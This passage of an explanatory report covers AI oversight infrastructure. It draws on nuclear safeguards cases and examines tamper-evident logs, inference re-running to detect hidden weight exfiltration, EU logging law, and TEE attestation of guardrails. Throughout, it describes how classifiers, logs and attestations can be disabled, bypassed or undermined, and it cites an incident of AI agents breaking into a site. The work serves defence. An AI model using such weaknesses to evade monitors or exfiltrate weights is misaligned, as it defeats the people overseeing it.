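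The board had reported Iran once before, in 2006. That time the Security Council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). In 2026 the governments that had to act on the agency's findings no longer agreed, although the agency was no worse at detection.

A response can also make detection harder. Iran announced the removal of the cameras on the day of the board's vote in 2022, and it ended the Cairo agreement on the day of another vote in 2025. The second case is less clear, because Iran had already called that agreement void and had taken no steps to carry it out, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Still, an inspector who needs the host's permission has a reason to hesitate before pressing a complaint. An auditor whose access an AI company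 can withdraw is in a similar position.

Iran blames the attacks for the standoff. It says that the United States, as a board member, would receive information from inspections, and that there is no guarantee this information would not help plan more strikes. It also points to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. The four Western governments answer that, according to the agency, no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out.

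That answer doesn't address Iran's objection, which is about who would use the information. Iran has been bombed twice, so it has an understandable reason to keep a plant's location secret. But it would behave the same way if it were moving uranium to a hidden plant, and nobody outside Iran can tell whether it is without inspections. The agency maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In November 2026 the agency was asking for "incremental steps" towards access, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

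AI companies could avoid some of this by deciding in advance how to respond. A company might commit to pausing a model whenever an outside monitor stops working for more than an hour, whatever the reason. The pause would then not require a vote, although someone inside the company could still refuse to carry it out.

### An unknown saboteur at Doel 4

On 5 August 2014 someone opened a valve by hand at Doel 4, a reactor in northern Belgium that the utility Electrabel operated. The valve let staff drain the turbine's lubricating oil into an emergency tank in case of fire. There was no fire, and nobody had ordered the valve opened. About 65,000 litres of oil ran out in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS' *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*.

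Workers noticed the falling oil level and the plant shut down automatically, but too late to prevent severe damage to the turbine. The turbine was in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and the regulator said the incident had not affected the safety of workers or the public. The repair cost €30 million and the reactor restarted on 19 December, four and a half months after the shutdown, as AFP reported in *Drone spotted over Belgium nuclear plant* (2014). The lost output probably cost far more. Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014) put the possible loss at €40 million a month, or about €180 million for the whole outage.

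The evidence pointed to an insider. Electrabel found no damage to the valve and said that no outsiders had entered the plant. The regulator concluded that someone had probably caused the leak deliberately by hand, and World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* attributed the act to "a worker". Federal prosecutors took over the case because of a possible terrorist motive, which they would neither confirm nor exclude. But no camera covered the area around the valve, according to The Brussels Times' *The seven-year-long investigation into an attempted sabotage of the Doel* (2021), and the inquiry never established who had opened it.

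The Doel case is nearly the reverse of the Iranian one. Belgian prosecutors had the power to charge the saboteur but didn't know who it was. In Iran, everyone knew who had ordered the removal of the agency's cameras, but no authority could make the country reinstall them.

The regulator imposed stricter security on all Belgian nuclear plants, according to The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations*. The plants later made more use of cameras and two-person control, a rule that also appears in draft security standards for AI facilities. In August 2014, a camera near the valve could have shown who was there, and a worker who had to enter with a colleague would have needed an accomplice or an unobserved moment.

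Staff may need to open a valve like this one quickly in a fire, and two-person control could slow them down, whereas a camera wouldn't. AI companies have comparable emergency controls. For example, an engineer on call at night may have to switch off a classifier that has started blocking every request. The company could let one person do this, provided that the switch immediately alerts several others and they ask for an explanation the next morning.

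### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nuclear inspectors benefit from dealing with a physical substance. If someone moves a kilogram of uranium to a secret plant, the declared store is a kilogram short, and inspectors can find the shortfall by weighing what remains. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall to find.

Seals and cameras also rely on a person having to come near the thing they protect, as with the valve at Doel and the drums in a storeroom. But an administrator can change an AI monitor's settings from another city without breaking a seal in the server room. Physical safeguards, including the tamper protection that engineers are developing for AI chips, are little help in detecting changes made over the network.

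Software is easier to check than uranium in one respect. Measuring uranium takes instruments and time, and some of the total may remain an estimate. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of Iran's 440.9 kg, for example, and estimated the rest from the plants' past operation. Comparing hashes of a monitor's program takes seconds and requires no estimate. But the comparison covers only the copy checked, and a company may be running thousands.

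Inspectors also know roughly how much material they can miss before it becomes serious, and they use the 25 kg threshold to decide how precise their measurements need to be. No one has set an equivalent for AI oversight, such as how many hours of missing logs should count as serious. That number would depend on what the model was doing in those hours.

A log of model use is more like the recordings from Iran's centrifuge workshops than a store of uranium, because it records activity. If a company's logging stops for a week, nobody can go back and measure that week. The 2021 arrangement might appeal to an AI company that worries about its users' privacy, because the company would keep the logs on its own premises under an outsider's seal, and the outsider would read them only in agreed circumstances. The seal would show whether anyone had opened the logs, but it would not oblige the company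 to hand them over. Iran could keep its recordings from the agency without needing to break a seal.

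## Records of model use that cannot be changed unnoticed

A nuclear inspector can compare a seal with the photograph taken when it was installed. A log of model use needs a similar check, because the administrator who maintains it is often the person best able to alter it, as at Ubiquiti. People can add entries to an append-only log but cannot remove or alter any unnoticed. An administrator may still be able to edit the file, but it will then no longer match a short value that somebody else has kept.

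### Chaining the entries

The simplest append-only log is a hash chain. The logging program hashes each new entry together with the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, H is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, and h₀ is an agreed starting value. Each hash depends on its own entry and all earlier ones, so if someone alters entry 400, hash 400 and every later hash will change.

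The chain alone gives little protection against an administrator who controls the whole file, because a computer can recalculate a thousand hashes in well under a second. The new chain is internally correct, so only someone who kept the old value of h₁₀₀₀ can tell that the chain has changed.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a log for a machine that only occasionally contacts a trusted computer. One example is an electronic wallet that connects to a bank now and then. The wallet and the bank share a secret key at the start. The wallet authenticates each entry with the current key, then hashes that key to get the next one and erases the old one. Nobody can practically run a hash function backwards, so a thief who breaks into the wallet on Friday and gets that day's key cannot work out Thursday's. The thief can delete Thursday's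 entries but cannot forge replacements. The bank can calculate every key from the first one, so it will detect the tampering the next time the wallet connects.

This design assumes that the machine is uncompromised at first and that an attacker takes control of it later. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that nothing can protect entries written after that, since the machine will record whatever the attacker wants. Kelsey repeated the warning in an email that Travis H. passed on to a cryptography mailing list (*Interesting bit of a quote*, 2006). The assumption doesn't hold for an administrator who has run the log since its first day, because they have controlled the machine from the start.

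### From a chain to a tree

Hash chains are also slow to check. To confirm that an old entry belongs to the chain, a checker has to work through every entry that came after it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that this might take 800 MB of data for a randomly chosen entry in a log of 80 million. Their design needed 3 KB. It is based on a Merkle tree, in which a program hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, called the root, remains.

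Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand. Suppose instead that the entries are two-digit numbers, and that the "hash" of two numbers a and b is the last two digits of 3a + 7b. Changing the second of four entries from 45 to 46 then changes the root from 95 to 16:

| | Original log | Altered log |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 12, 45, 30, 88 | 12, **46**, 30, 88 |
| Hash of the first pair | 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, so 51 | 3 × 12 + 7 × 46 = 358, so **58** |
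| Hash of the second pair | 3 × 30 + 7 × 88 = 706, so 06 | 06 |
| Root | 3 × 51 + 7 × 6 = 195, so 95 | 3 × 58 + 7 × 6 = 216, so **16** |

Unlike SHA-256, this toy hash would be useless in practice, since anyone could find other entries that give a root of 95.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. To prove that 45 is there, the log's keeper sends the checker its neighbour, 12, and the hash of the other pair, 06. The checker calculates 51 from 12 and 45, then 95 from 51 and 06, and compares 95 with the root they already hold. The checker never sees the other two entries, 30 and 88.

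The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree below the root. A log of 1,048,576 entries has 20 such levels, because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, so an inclusion proof needs 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes. Doubling the size of the log adds only one more hash. (By this arithmetic, a log of 80 million events needs 27 hashes, or 864 bytes. The 3 KB in Crosby and Wallach's test presumably included other data.)

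To confirm that the log has only grown since yesterday, the checker needs a consistency proof, because an inclusion proof doesn't compare the two versions. Suppose the original log gains four more entries, whose combined hash is 40. The new root is the last two digits of 3 × 95 + 7 × 40 = 565, or 65. A checker who kept the old root, 95, needs only the number 40 to confirm that the new log begins with the same four entries. If the keeper had changed 45 to 46 in the meantime, the new root would be 28, and with a real hash function the keeper could not find a value that would make 95 lead to 28. Consistency proofs are longer when the old log doesn't fill exactly half of the new tree, but a million entries still require only about 20 hashes.

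Crosby and Wallach treat the log's keeper as untrustworthy from the start and rely on auditors to demand both kinds of proof. This is a much better match than the electronic wallet for an insider who runs the log.

### Why outsiders must hold the root

As with a hash chain, the proofs are worthless if the keeper can replace the value the checker uses. But if a regulator or an outside auditor already has last night's root, a tree rebuilt from altered records won't match it. An outsider who keeps roots for this purpose is called a witness.

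Witnessing requires little data and reveals almost nothing about the log. A company that sent out a new root every minute would send about 46 KB a day, and a witness could not reconstruct anybody's conversation from the roots. A root protects only the entries that were in the log when the company sent it, so with one root a day, an insider could have up to 24 hours to alter an entry before any witness had a root that covered it.

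The log should have more than one witness, and the witnesses have to compare what they receive. Otherwise a dishonest keeper could maintain two logs and show one to the regulator and the other to customers, and each log would pass every test on its own. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors exchange the roots they receive, or that the keeper publish each root where everyone sees the same one. They also assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible, and they point out that tampering with an entry goes undiscovered if nobody audits that entry.

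The best-known use of such logs is Certificate Transparency. Web browsers use certificates to tell a bank's real site from an imitation, but a company that issues certificates may give one to the wrong person by mistake or after a break-in. Certificate Transparency records certificates in public logs, where the bank can look for any it did not request. Nordberg (2014) noted in *Auditable logs?* that these logs use Merkle trees in the way Crosby and Wallach describe.

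Certificate Transparency's entries are public, and banks have a good reason to read them. Far fewer people can check records of chatbot conversations, because the conversations are private. But an AI company could send a receipt with each answer, and a customer's software could later use it to request an inclusion proof. Most people would never do this, but a few business customers who checked automatically would still make it risky for an insider to remove entries, as long as the insider did not know who those customers were.

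### An inference ledger and a model ledger

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas to the theft of language models. An attacker who controls the servers that run a model could hide pieces of its weights in ordinary-looking answers. To detect this, the paper proposes logging every exchange and having a separate, trusted server re-run a random sample to check whether the model would have given those answers.

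One proposal is to protect the records with two Merkle trees. The "inference ledger" has an entry for each exchange. The underlying log holds the input, the output and the random seed, along with references to the exact versions of the model and code. The "model ledger" has an entry for each saved version of the model. A server that loads an exchange or a model hashes it and checks that the hash is in the right ledger. A trusted logging device can sign the hashes with a key that no other machine has. Other systems that use the ledgers record the hashes they encounter and periodically check that those hashes are still in the ledgers. Anyone rewriting a ledger would therefore have to compromise many systems at once.

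In this description, the company's own systems do the checking. That is reasonable for protecting its own property, but customers and regulators who want assurance about oversight would also need outside witnesses. The paper's experiments tested only the re-running, and the ledgers are a proposal in its appendix.

Re-running works because a language model's random choices come from a seed. The same model with the same seed should choose the same tokens, but computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are, and this occasionally changes the choice. Rinberg and colleagues gave OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times. At about 95% of the positions in the resulting texts, only one next token ever appeared. This rose to 99.8% when they ran the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on their own equipment. The checking server therefore estimates how likely it is that ordinary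 rounding differences produced each token, and flags tokens for which this is too unlikely. It can process a whole answer at once instead of token by token, so it uses the hardware much more efficiently than generating the answer did.

The test used four open models and 500 prompts from a public collection of real conversations. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model, less than 0.5% of the capacity of its answers could carry stolen data without detection. Stealing one terabyte of weights would therefore take more than 200 days instead of about one. These figures are upper limits on how fast an attacker could steal data, calculated from the tokens that the checker would accept, so a real attacker would probably be slower.

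The paper gives two different rates of false alarms, below 10⁻² (1%) in its abstract and 10⁻²% (0.01%) in its list of contributions. In an answer of 500 tokens, 1% would mean about five false alarms, whereas 0.01% would mean one false alarm in every 20 such answers. At the lower rate, reviewers could perhaps investigate the alarms in a small sample. At the higher rate, the company would have to rely on totals for each user or machine, which Rinberg and colleagues expect it to do anyway.

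The guarantees rest on several assumptions, and the paper suggests ways to support each of them:

| Assumption | Suggested support |
|---|---|
| The checking server runs its code faithfully | Simple code, isolated hardware, or several servers run by independent teams |
| The company logs every exchange correctly and stores the logs securely | The two ledgers and the signed hashes |
| Nobody can predict or influence which exchanges the server checks | Random selection inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor |
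| The checking server does not itself leak the weights | Tight limits on the data that can leave it |
| Nobody can manipulate the random seeds | A trusted random-number generator and limits on retries |

The paper also excludes attackers with unrestricted physical access to the hardware. It is reasonable to assume correct logging in a study of weight theft, but for oversight the main doubt is whether the logging is correct. The ledgers protect a record only after the system has written it.

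### From weight theft to oversight

The model ledger is the easiest part to adapt. A company could also use it to register approved versions of its safety classifiers, monitor settings and system prompts. Each entry in the inference ledger would then identify the versions in use and give the classifiers' results. If someone switched a classifier off, its results would be missing from that point on. In xAI's case, the entries from 3:15 a.m. onward would have referred to a prompt that no reviewer had approved.

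A checker can also re-run the approved classifier on a logged exchange and compare its score with the recorded one. This should be easier than checking the model's answers, because scoring normally involves no randomness. Rinberg and colleagues note that their method also catches ordinary bugs, which gives a company a commercial reason to pay for it.

The 200-fold slowdown hinders a thief who has to move a terabyte, but it does not give the same protection against tampering with oversight. Someone who tampers may only want to hide one conversation, which a random sample would almost certainly miss.

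Sampling is much better at detecting that someone has switched off a safeguard for everybody. Rinberg and colleagues calculate, using the same arithmetic as Colorado's ballot audits, that if 1% of messages are bad, a sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. If someone turned off a classifier for an hour and traffic was even throughout the day, about 4% of the day's messages would lack a classifier result, and a sample of 460 would almost certainly include some of them. If the outage lasted one minute, the same sample would have only about a 27% chance of including an affected message, but a sample of 12,460 would have a chance of more than 99.9%.

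The hashing itself should be practical. In one example, Rinberg and colleagues assume a terabyte of text a day in 2 KB messages, which is 500 million messages, or about 5,800 new log entries a second. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype logged 1,750 entries a second on a single processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware handled the signatures. An inclusion proof for a full day's log would need 29 hashes, or 928 bytes.

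### Exchanges that never reach the log

A log cannot show an event that nobody entered or prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it. The Merkle tree would preserve a false entry unchanged. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client could insert garbage, and Rinberg and colleagues recognise that a server might send out one answer and log another.

Newer systems have the same limits. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a security layer for AI agents that chains its audit records and can verify them later. The layer assumes nobody has fully compromised the computer it runs on, so it offers little protection against that computer's administrator. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a signed record that ties together a grant application, the model and the resulting score, but stresses that such a record cannot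 show the evaluation was fair. Likewise, an intact record of a classifier's result does not show that the result was correct.

A company can help prevent missing entries with a gateway, a separate system that every message has to pass through. Rinberg and colleagues would let an answer leave the data centre only if it matches a request. For oversight, the gateway could also hold back each answer until the log has accepted its entry. But if the log fails, the company has to choose between stopping the chatbot and letting it run without a record, and managers will be under pressure to keep it running. The gateway also needs its own administrators, preferably from a different team from those who run the model.

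An easier check is to compare the log with billing records. Many business customers pay by the token, so the number of tokens logged for them should roughly match the number on their bills. This comparison would reveal a large gap in the log, but it would not detect the loss of one exchange or cover use by free users or the company's own staff.

Re-running a sample of entries is the main way to detect false ones. This requires a second trusted system, enough computing power to re-run the sample, and an archive of every model version and its software for as long as anyone might want to check. The company also has to record the random seeds. Alternatively, the hardware can sign a statement identifying the program that produced each answer.

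### Deleted conversations and privacy

If an insider deletes a conversation, its hash can show that the log once contained it but cannot restore the text. Schneier and Kelsey say that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that preventing it requires hardware that nobody can overwrite, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. Crosby and Wallach rely on copies kept elsewhere.

Copies need not be expensive to store. At a terabyte a day, six months of text would take up about 180 terabytes. Privacy is a greater concern, because every copy is another place from which a thief could steal people's conversations or a court could demand them. Encryption helps by letting an outside organisation store a copy it cannot read. But if the company holds the only key, an insider could make the copy unreadable by destroying that key, so someone outside should hold a spare key or part of one.

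Schneier and Kelsey's design allows finer control over which entries an auditor can read. Each entry has its own encryption key, which depends partly on the entry's type, and a trusted party decides which keys to hand out. An auditor could therefore receive the keys to the classifiers' results and the changes to settings, but not to the conversations.

Users may also ask a company to delete their conversations, and sometimes have a legal right to this. The company can delete the text and leave its hash in the tree, but an investigator who finds the gap needs to know whether a user requested the deletion or an insider tampered with the record. Crosby and Wallach propose "safe deletion", in which entries carry labels, such as expiry dates, and the company can later prove that it deleted only entries that an agreed rule allowed. Someone who can quietly change the rule can still have every entry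 deleted early, much as Sharp shortened the retention period for some of Ubiquiti's logs, so the log should also record each change to the rule.

Investigations create a further privacy problem, because reviewers may read flagged exchanges. Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting suspicious tokens under pseudonyms that change after a short period. Reviewers would look more closely only when the count for a pseudonym passed a set limit. This protects most users' privacy, but it makes slow misuse harder to spot, since the count restarts with each new pseudonym.

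### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include systems that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain products. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. Article 26 sets a similar minimum for organisations that use the systems.

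None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before the first of the old deadlines.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
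|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. For products, the European Commission may also limit how Articles 12 and 19 apply where other EU legislation gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

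The logging articles do not require tamper evidence. A provider could comply with the retention rule by keeping six months of logs in a file that its administrator can edit. Article 15 does require high-risk systems to withstand attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance, but it refers to "unauthorised third parties", which does not clearly cover an employee with a valid password. The retention rule would prohibit a one-day limit like Sharp's on any logs it covers, but it would normally allow a company to cut retention from five years to six months.

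Technical standards may require more. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. The law presumes that providers who follow these standards comply with the corresponding requirements, so a standard that called for tamper-evident logs would give providers a strong reason to keep them, even though following it would be voluntary.

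Most conversations with general-purpose chatbots fall outside the logging duties because the Act does not classify these systems as high-risk. Its separate rules for the underlying models, which began to apply in August 2025, set no minimum period for keeping users' conversations.

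## Proof that a safety filter ran, and the problem of physical access

An append-only log can preserve a safety classifier's result, but it cannot show that the classifier produced it. Hardware can supply some of the missing evidence if the company runs the classifier in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The processor can then provide remote attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running, and someone in another country can check the signature.

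This is good protection against an administrator who has only a password. It is much weaker against a person who can open the server.

### How remote attestation works

Cloud companies usually divide each server among several customers. A program called the hypervisor keeps the customers' virtual machines apart, and whoever controls it can normally read or change anything inside them. Background checks and access audits discourage abuse, but Asad, McClurg and Woodhead point out in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) that these controls are administrative and don't remove the technical ability to read or change customers' data.

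Their primer describes the TEE that AMD builds into its server processors. The TEE encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has, and it detects the hypervisor's attempts to tamper with that memory. A small security processor on the same chip holds the keys.

When a virtual machine starts, the security processor computes a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents, called a measurement. It puts the measurement in a report and signs the report with a key certified by AMD. A customer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected one. If an administrator has changed a single line of the program, the measurements will differ.

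The customer therefore needs to know which measurement to expect, and can usually find out by building the program from published source code and hashing the result. But a match establishes "identity, not behavior", as Asad and colleagues put it, so a program that contained a backdoor when people approved it will still match.

A TEE also cannot keep a program running, because whoever controls the server can stop it or cut the power. This matters less for oversight if users' software rejects responses without a valid attestation, because switching off the classifier then causes an interruption that people will notice. If nothing checks the attestation, someone can still switch off the classifier unnoticed.

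### Proof-of-Guardrail, step by step

Many people talk to AI agents run by strangers, such as a bot on a messaging service. The developer may claim that the bot uses a well-known guardrail, but users cannot check this, and the developer may not want to publish the bot's instructions. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to prove that a particular guardrail handled a particular message. The paper is concerned with developers who skip or misconfigure a guardrail, negligently or deliberately, but an employee who switched one off without approval would leave users in the same position.

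The design puts the guardrail, g, inside a public "wrapper" program, f. All of the agent's inputs and outputs pass through f.

1. The developer loads f into a TEE, which computes the measurement m, a hash of f that covers the guardrail and its settings.
2. The developer then loads the private agent, A. Because this happens after the measurement, A can stay secret.
3. A user sends a message, x. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and produces a response, r.
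4. The wrapper computes d = Hash(x, r), a fingerprint of this exchange. The TEE signs an attestation, σ, that contains both m and d. The developer has no access to the signing key.
5. The user receives r and σ.

The user, or a program acting for them, then makes three checks. The signature must match the certificate that the TEE's provider publishes, which shows that a genuine TEE produced the attestation. The measurement must match the one the user computed from the public code of f, which shows that the right program ran. Finally, the user hashes the message they sent and the response they received, and compares the result with d, because a valid attestation might otherwise belong to another conversation.

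The measurement does not cover the agent, which normally includes the system prompt. An unapproved edit like the one to Grok's prompt in May 2025 would therefore have left m unchanged, and all three checks would have passed. A company could extend the proof to its prompt by moving the prompt into the wrapper, but it would then have to publish the prompt.

### What the tests found

Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and ran it in a TEE on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. They then tampered with it in three ways:

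| What they changed | Check that failed | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| A line of the guardrail's code | Measurement, m | 10 of 10 trials |
| A random byte of the attestation | Signature | 100 of 100 |
| The response shown to the user | Hash of the exchange, d | 100 of 100 |

Cryptography predicts perfect scores here, so the trials mainly confirm that the software works as designed. They did not test attacks on the hardware.

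The system was 34% slower on average than the same agent without a TEE. On one set of test questions, generating a response took about 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1, and the guardrail took 0.55 seconds instead of 0.42. These times varied a lot between responses, so the averages are rough. Producing the attestation added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took the user five milliseconds. Most people would accept this delay in a chatbot.

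The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary server that could run the same agent. The main reason is that this TEE has to hold the guardrail's whole software environment in memory, which requires a larger machine. The difference in dollars is still small, at about $138 a month instead of $7.50. Both machines are small because the language models ran elsewhere, so the ratio is a poor guide to the cost for a company that runs large models on its own equipment.

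Running the models elsewhere also limits what the test proved. The wrapper contacted the experiment's safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, through a commercial service. The attestation showed that the wrapper was written to ask this service for a verdict and act on the answer, but not that the service ran the right classifier. Jin and colleagues leave it to users to decide which outside services to trust. That may be acceptable for a small developer, but an AI company worried about its own staff would need to put the classifier inside a TEE.

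### A filter can run and still miss things

Llama Guard 3 did poorly at finding unsafe content in the experiment. Its precision was 0.59, meaning that 59% of the messages it flagged were really unsafe. Its recall was 0.54, meaning that it flagged 54% of the unsafe messages. The F1 score combines the two, and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56

At these rates, for every 100 unsafe messages the classifier would catch 54, miss 46 and wrongly flag about 38 safe ones. Each of the 46 misses could come with a valid proof that the guardrail had run.

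Jin and colleagues therefore warn that developers should not advertise proof of execution as proof of safety. Their aim was not to improve the classifier, and a developer could put a better one in the wrapper. But their design requires the guardrail to be public, so a malicious developer can study it and look for harmful answers it lets through. A flaw in the wrapper might also let the unmeasured agent bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to text that cannot run as a program, and asking for proofs only of guardrails that experts consider best practice.

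They also recognise that a proof could make matters worse by leading people to trust an untrustworthy bot, such as a financial news bot that presents a valid proof while giving false advice. Few users are likely to read the guardrail's code or look up its error rate, and a cryptographic certificate sounds like a stronger guarantee than it is.

An AI company may prefer to keep its classifier secret, partly because a public one is easier to study. Outsiders who checked the classifier's measurement would then know only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE", as Imamura (2026) writes in *Attestable Audit*. The paper proposes using two more TEEs. One builds the program from its secret source code and signs a statement linking the code's hash to the finished program's measurement. The other runs automated tests on the same code and signs the results. An outsider can use the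 shared hash to connect the two statements without seeing the code.

The same method could certify a secret model's score on a test. Imamura demonstrated it on a much simpler task, running a standard security scanner on a Python script. He notes that a developer could run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. The people relying on the proof should therefore decide in advance which audit they require.

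### Proving an audit, an agent's actions or a server's software

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for users to confirm that the model they are talking to passed a stated audit. The developer sends the encrypted model to a TEE, and the auditor sends the same TEE the encrypted test questions and marking program. Neither sees the other's material. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed result in a public log. When a user sends a prompt, another TEE returns the response with an attestation that links the response to the model's hash and audit score.

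Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model, at 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). At those speeds, a 500-token response would take about four and a half minutes on the prototype and two and a half seconds on the GPU. The paper's summary gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this multiple matches the price of the same kind of server without a TEE. At the paper's own prices per 100,000 tokens, $5.80 for the prototype and $0.12 for the GPU, the prototype costs about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in TEEs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

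The design also lets a developer audit a compressed copy and deploy the full model, with proof that the copy came from the full model. The two may behave differently. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model got 51.4% right and the full one 58.9%. A gap like that would matter if a regulator's pass mark fell between the two scores. An audit before release also doesn't show that a safety classifier was working during a particular conversation months later.

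KNOX, which supervises AI agents that use tools such as email, comes closer to continuous oversight. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) designed it for the "regulatory sandboxes" that the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up, where companies test AI systems before selling them. As an example of what can go wrong, the paper cites the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

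Before an agent starts a task, KNOX lists the tools the agent should need, the order in which it should use them, the requests it may make to the operating system and the regulations that apply. A monitor compares each action with this list and allows or blocks it. For example, if a user asks the agent to summarise some product reviews and email the summary, the monitor should block an attempt to open the user's payment records. Every action and verdict goes into a signed record, which several regulators can each check without trusting the company or one another. The attestations added less than 1% to the running time on an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU.

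However, a language model judges whether each action complies with the regulations, and it can make mistakes. KNOX can prove that the model ran and what its verdict was, but not that the verdict was correct. These verdicts need separate testing, as Llama Guard's do.

Apple uses attestation on a much larger scale, in the servers that handle iPhone requests too demanding for the phone. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's technical description from 2024, explains that the company publishes an append-only log with a measurement of all the software these servers run. A phone encrypts its request so that only servers whose attested measurements appear in the log can read it. If an administrator installed altered software, no phone would use that server. The phone checks this automatically with every request, which avoids the main practical weakness of Proof-of-Guardrail, that somebody has to ask for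 the proof.

Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of listing its measurement in the log, so a release could be in use for almost three months before outside researchers can inspect it. The log would preserve evidence that Apple had approved a bad version, but it would not prevent the approval.

Apple built this system for privacy, which conflicts with oversight in one respect. The servers delete each request after answering it and have no general-purpose log, so nobody can search past conversations for misuse. A company worried about oversight tampering can use the attestation that supports Apple's claim of deletion to help prove that its own servers keep conversations. Attestation could also cover a safety classifier that checks requests in real time and stores nothing.

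| System | What it can prove | Who can check | Whom they have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | A particular public guardrail program handled this message and response | Any user who requests the proof | AWS, and any outside services the wrapper uses |
| Attestable Audits | The model that answered is tied to a stated audit result | Users and regulators | The maker of the TEE, which is AWS in the prototype |
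| KNOX | What an agent did, and which actions the monitor allowed or blocked | Several regulators, separately | Intel and Nvidia |
| Apple's software log | A server is running software that Apple has publicly listed | Users' devices; researchers | Apple |

All four deal with programs. A company could also run its offline monitors in a TEE and prove each day that they searched that day's log. But no attestation can show that an employee read any resulting alert or took it seriously.

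### What the chip makers leave out

AMD's guarantees cover attacks through software and, according to Asad and colleagues, assume that whoever physically hosts a running server will not attack the chip. In most clouds, the same company hosts the server and controls the hypervisor, so a customer has to trust the company not to attack the chip while distrusting its hypervisor. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) notes that Intel also excludes physical attacks, and that an attestation gives no details about where the machine is running.

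Research from 2025, publicised in Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* (2025), showed that someone with physical access and cheap equipment could undermine attestation. That October, Intel responded in a security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), that such attacks remained out of scope. Asad and colleagues likewise think the findings confirm that physical attacks belong outside the guarantee. They are right that the chip makers had not promised protection. But a regulator who receives an attestation needs to know whether it is true, whatever the maker promised.

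The research made some designers less willing to assume that encrypted memory would stop physical attackers. Earlier in 2025, Schnabl and colleagues had relied on it to keep out physical attackers as well. KNOX, which appeared a year after Intel's notice, explicitly excludes physical attackers from its threat model.

The exclusion matters less for a small developer who rents a server. In the Proof-of-Guardrail experiment, the developer could not reach the machine because it was in one of Amazon's buildings, and users were already trusting Amazon. The exclusion matters more if an AI company attests to its own classifiers on machines in its own data centre. The company's technicians then have the physical access that the guarantee leaves out, so they may be able to undermine the proof that the company is asking outsiders to accept.

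Attestation still greatly reduces the number of people who could tamper unnoticed, because a tamperer generally needs physical access to the machine, which locked cages, cameras and door records can help prevent or detect.

Chip makers remain a concern even if every data centre is secure. Asad and colleagues write that AMD's system "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one". Flaws that researchers found in the first generation of these AMD chips made it possible to forge attestations.

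### Showing where the machine is

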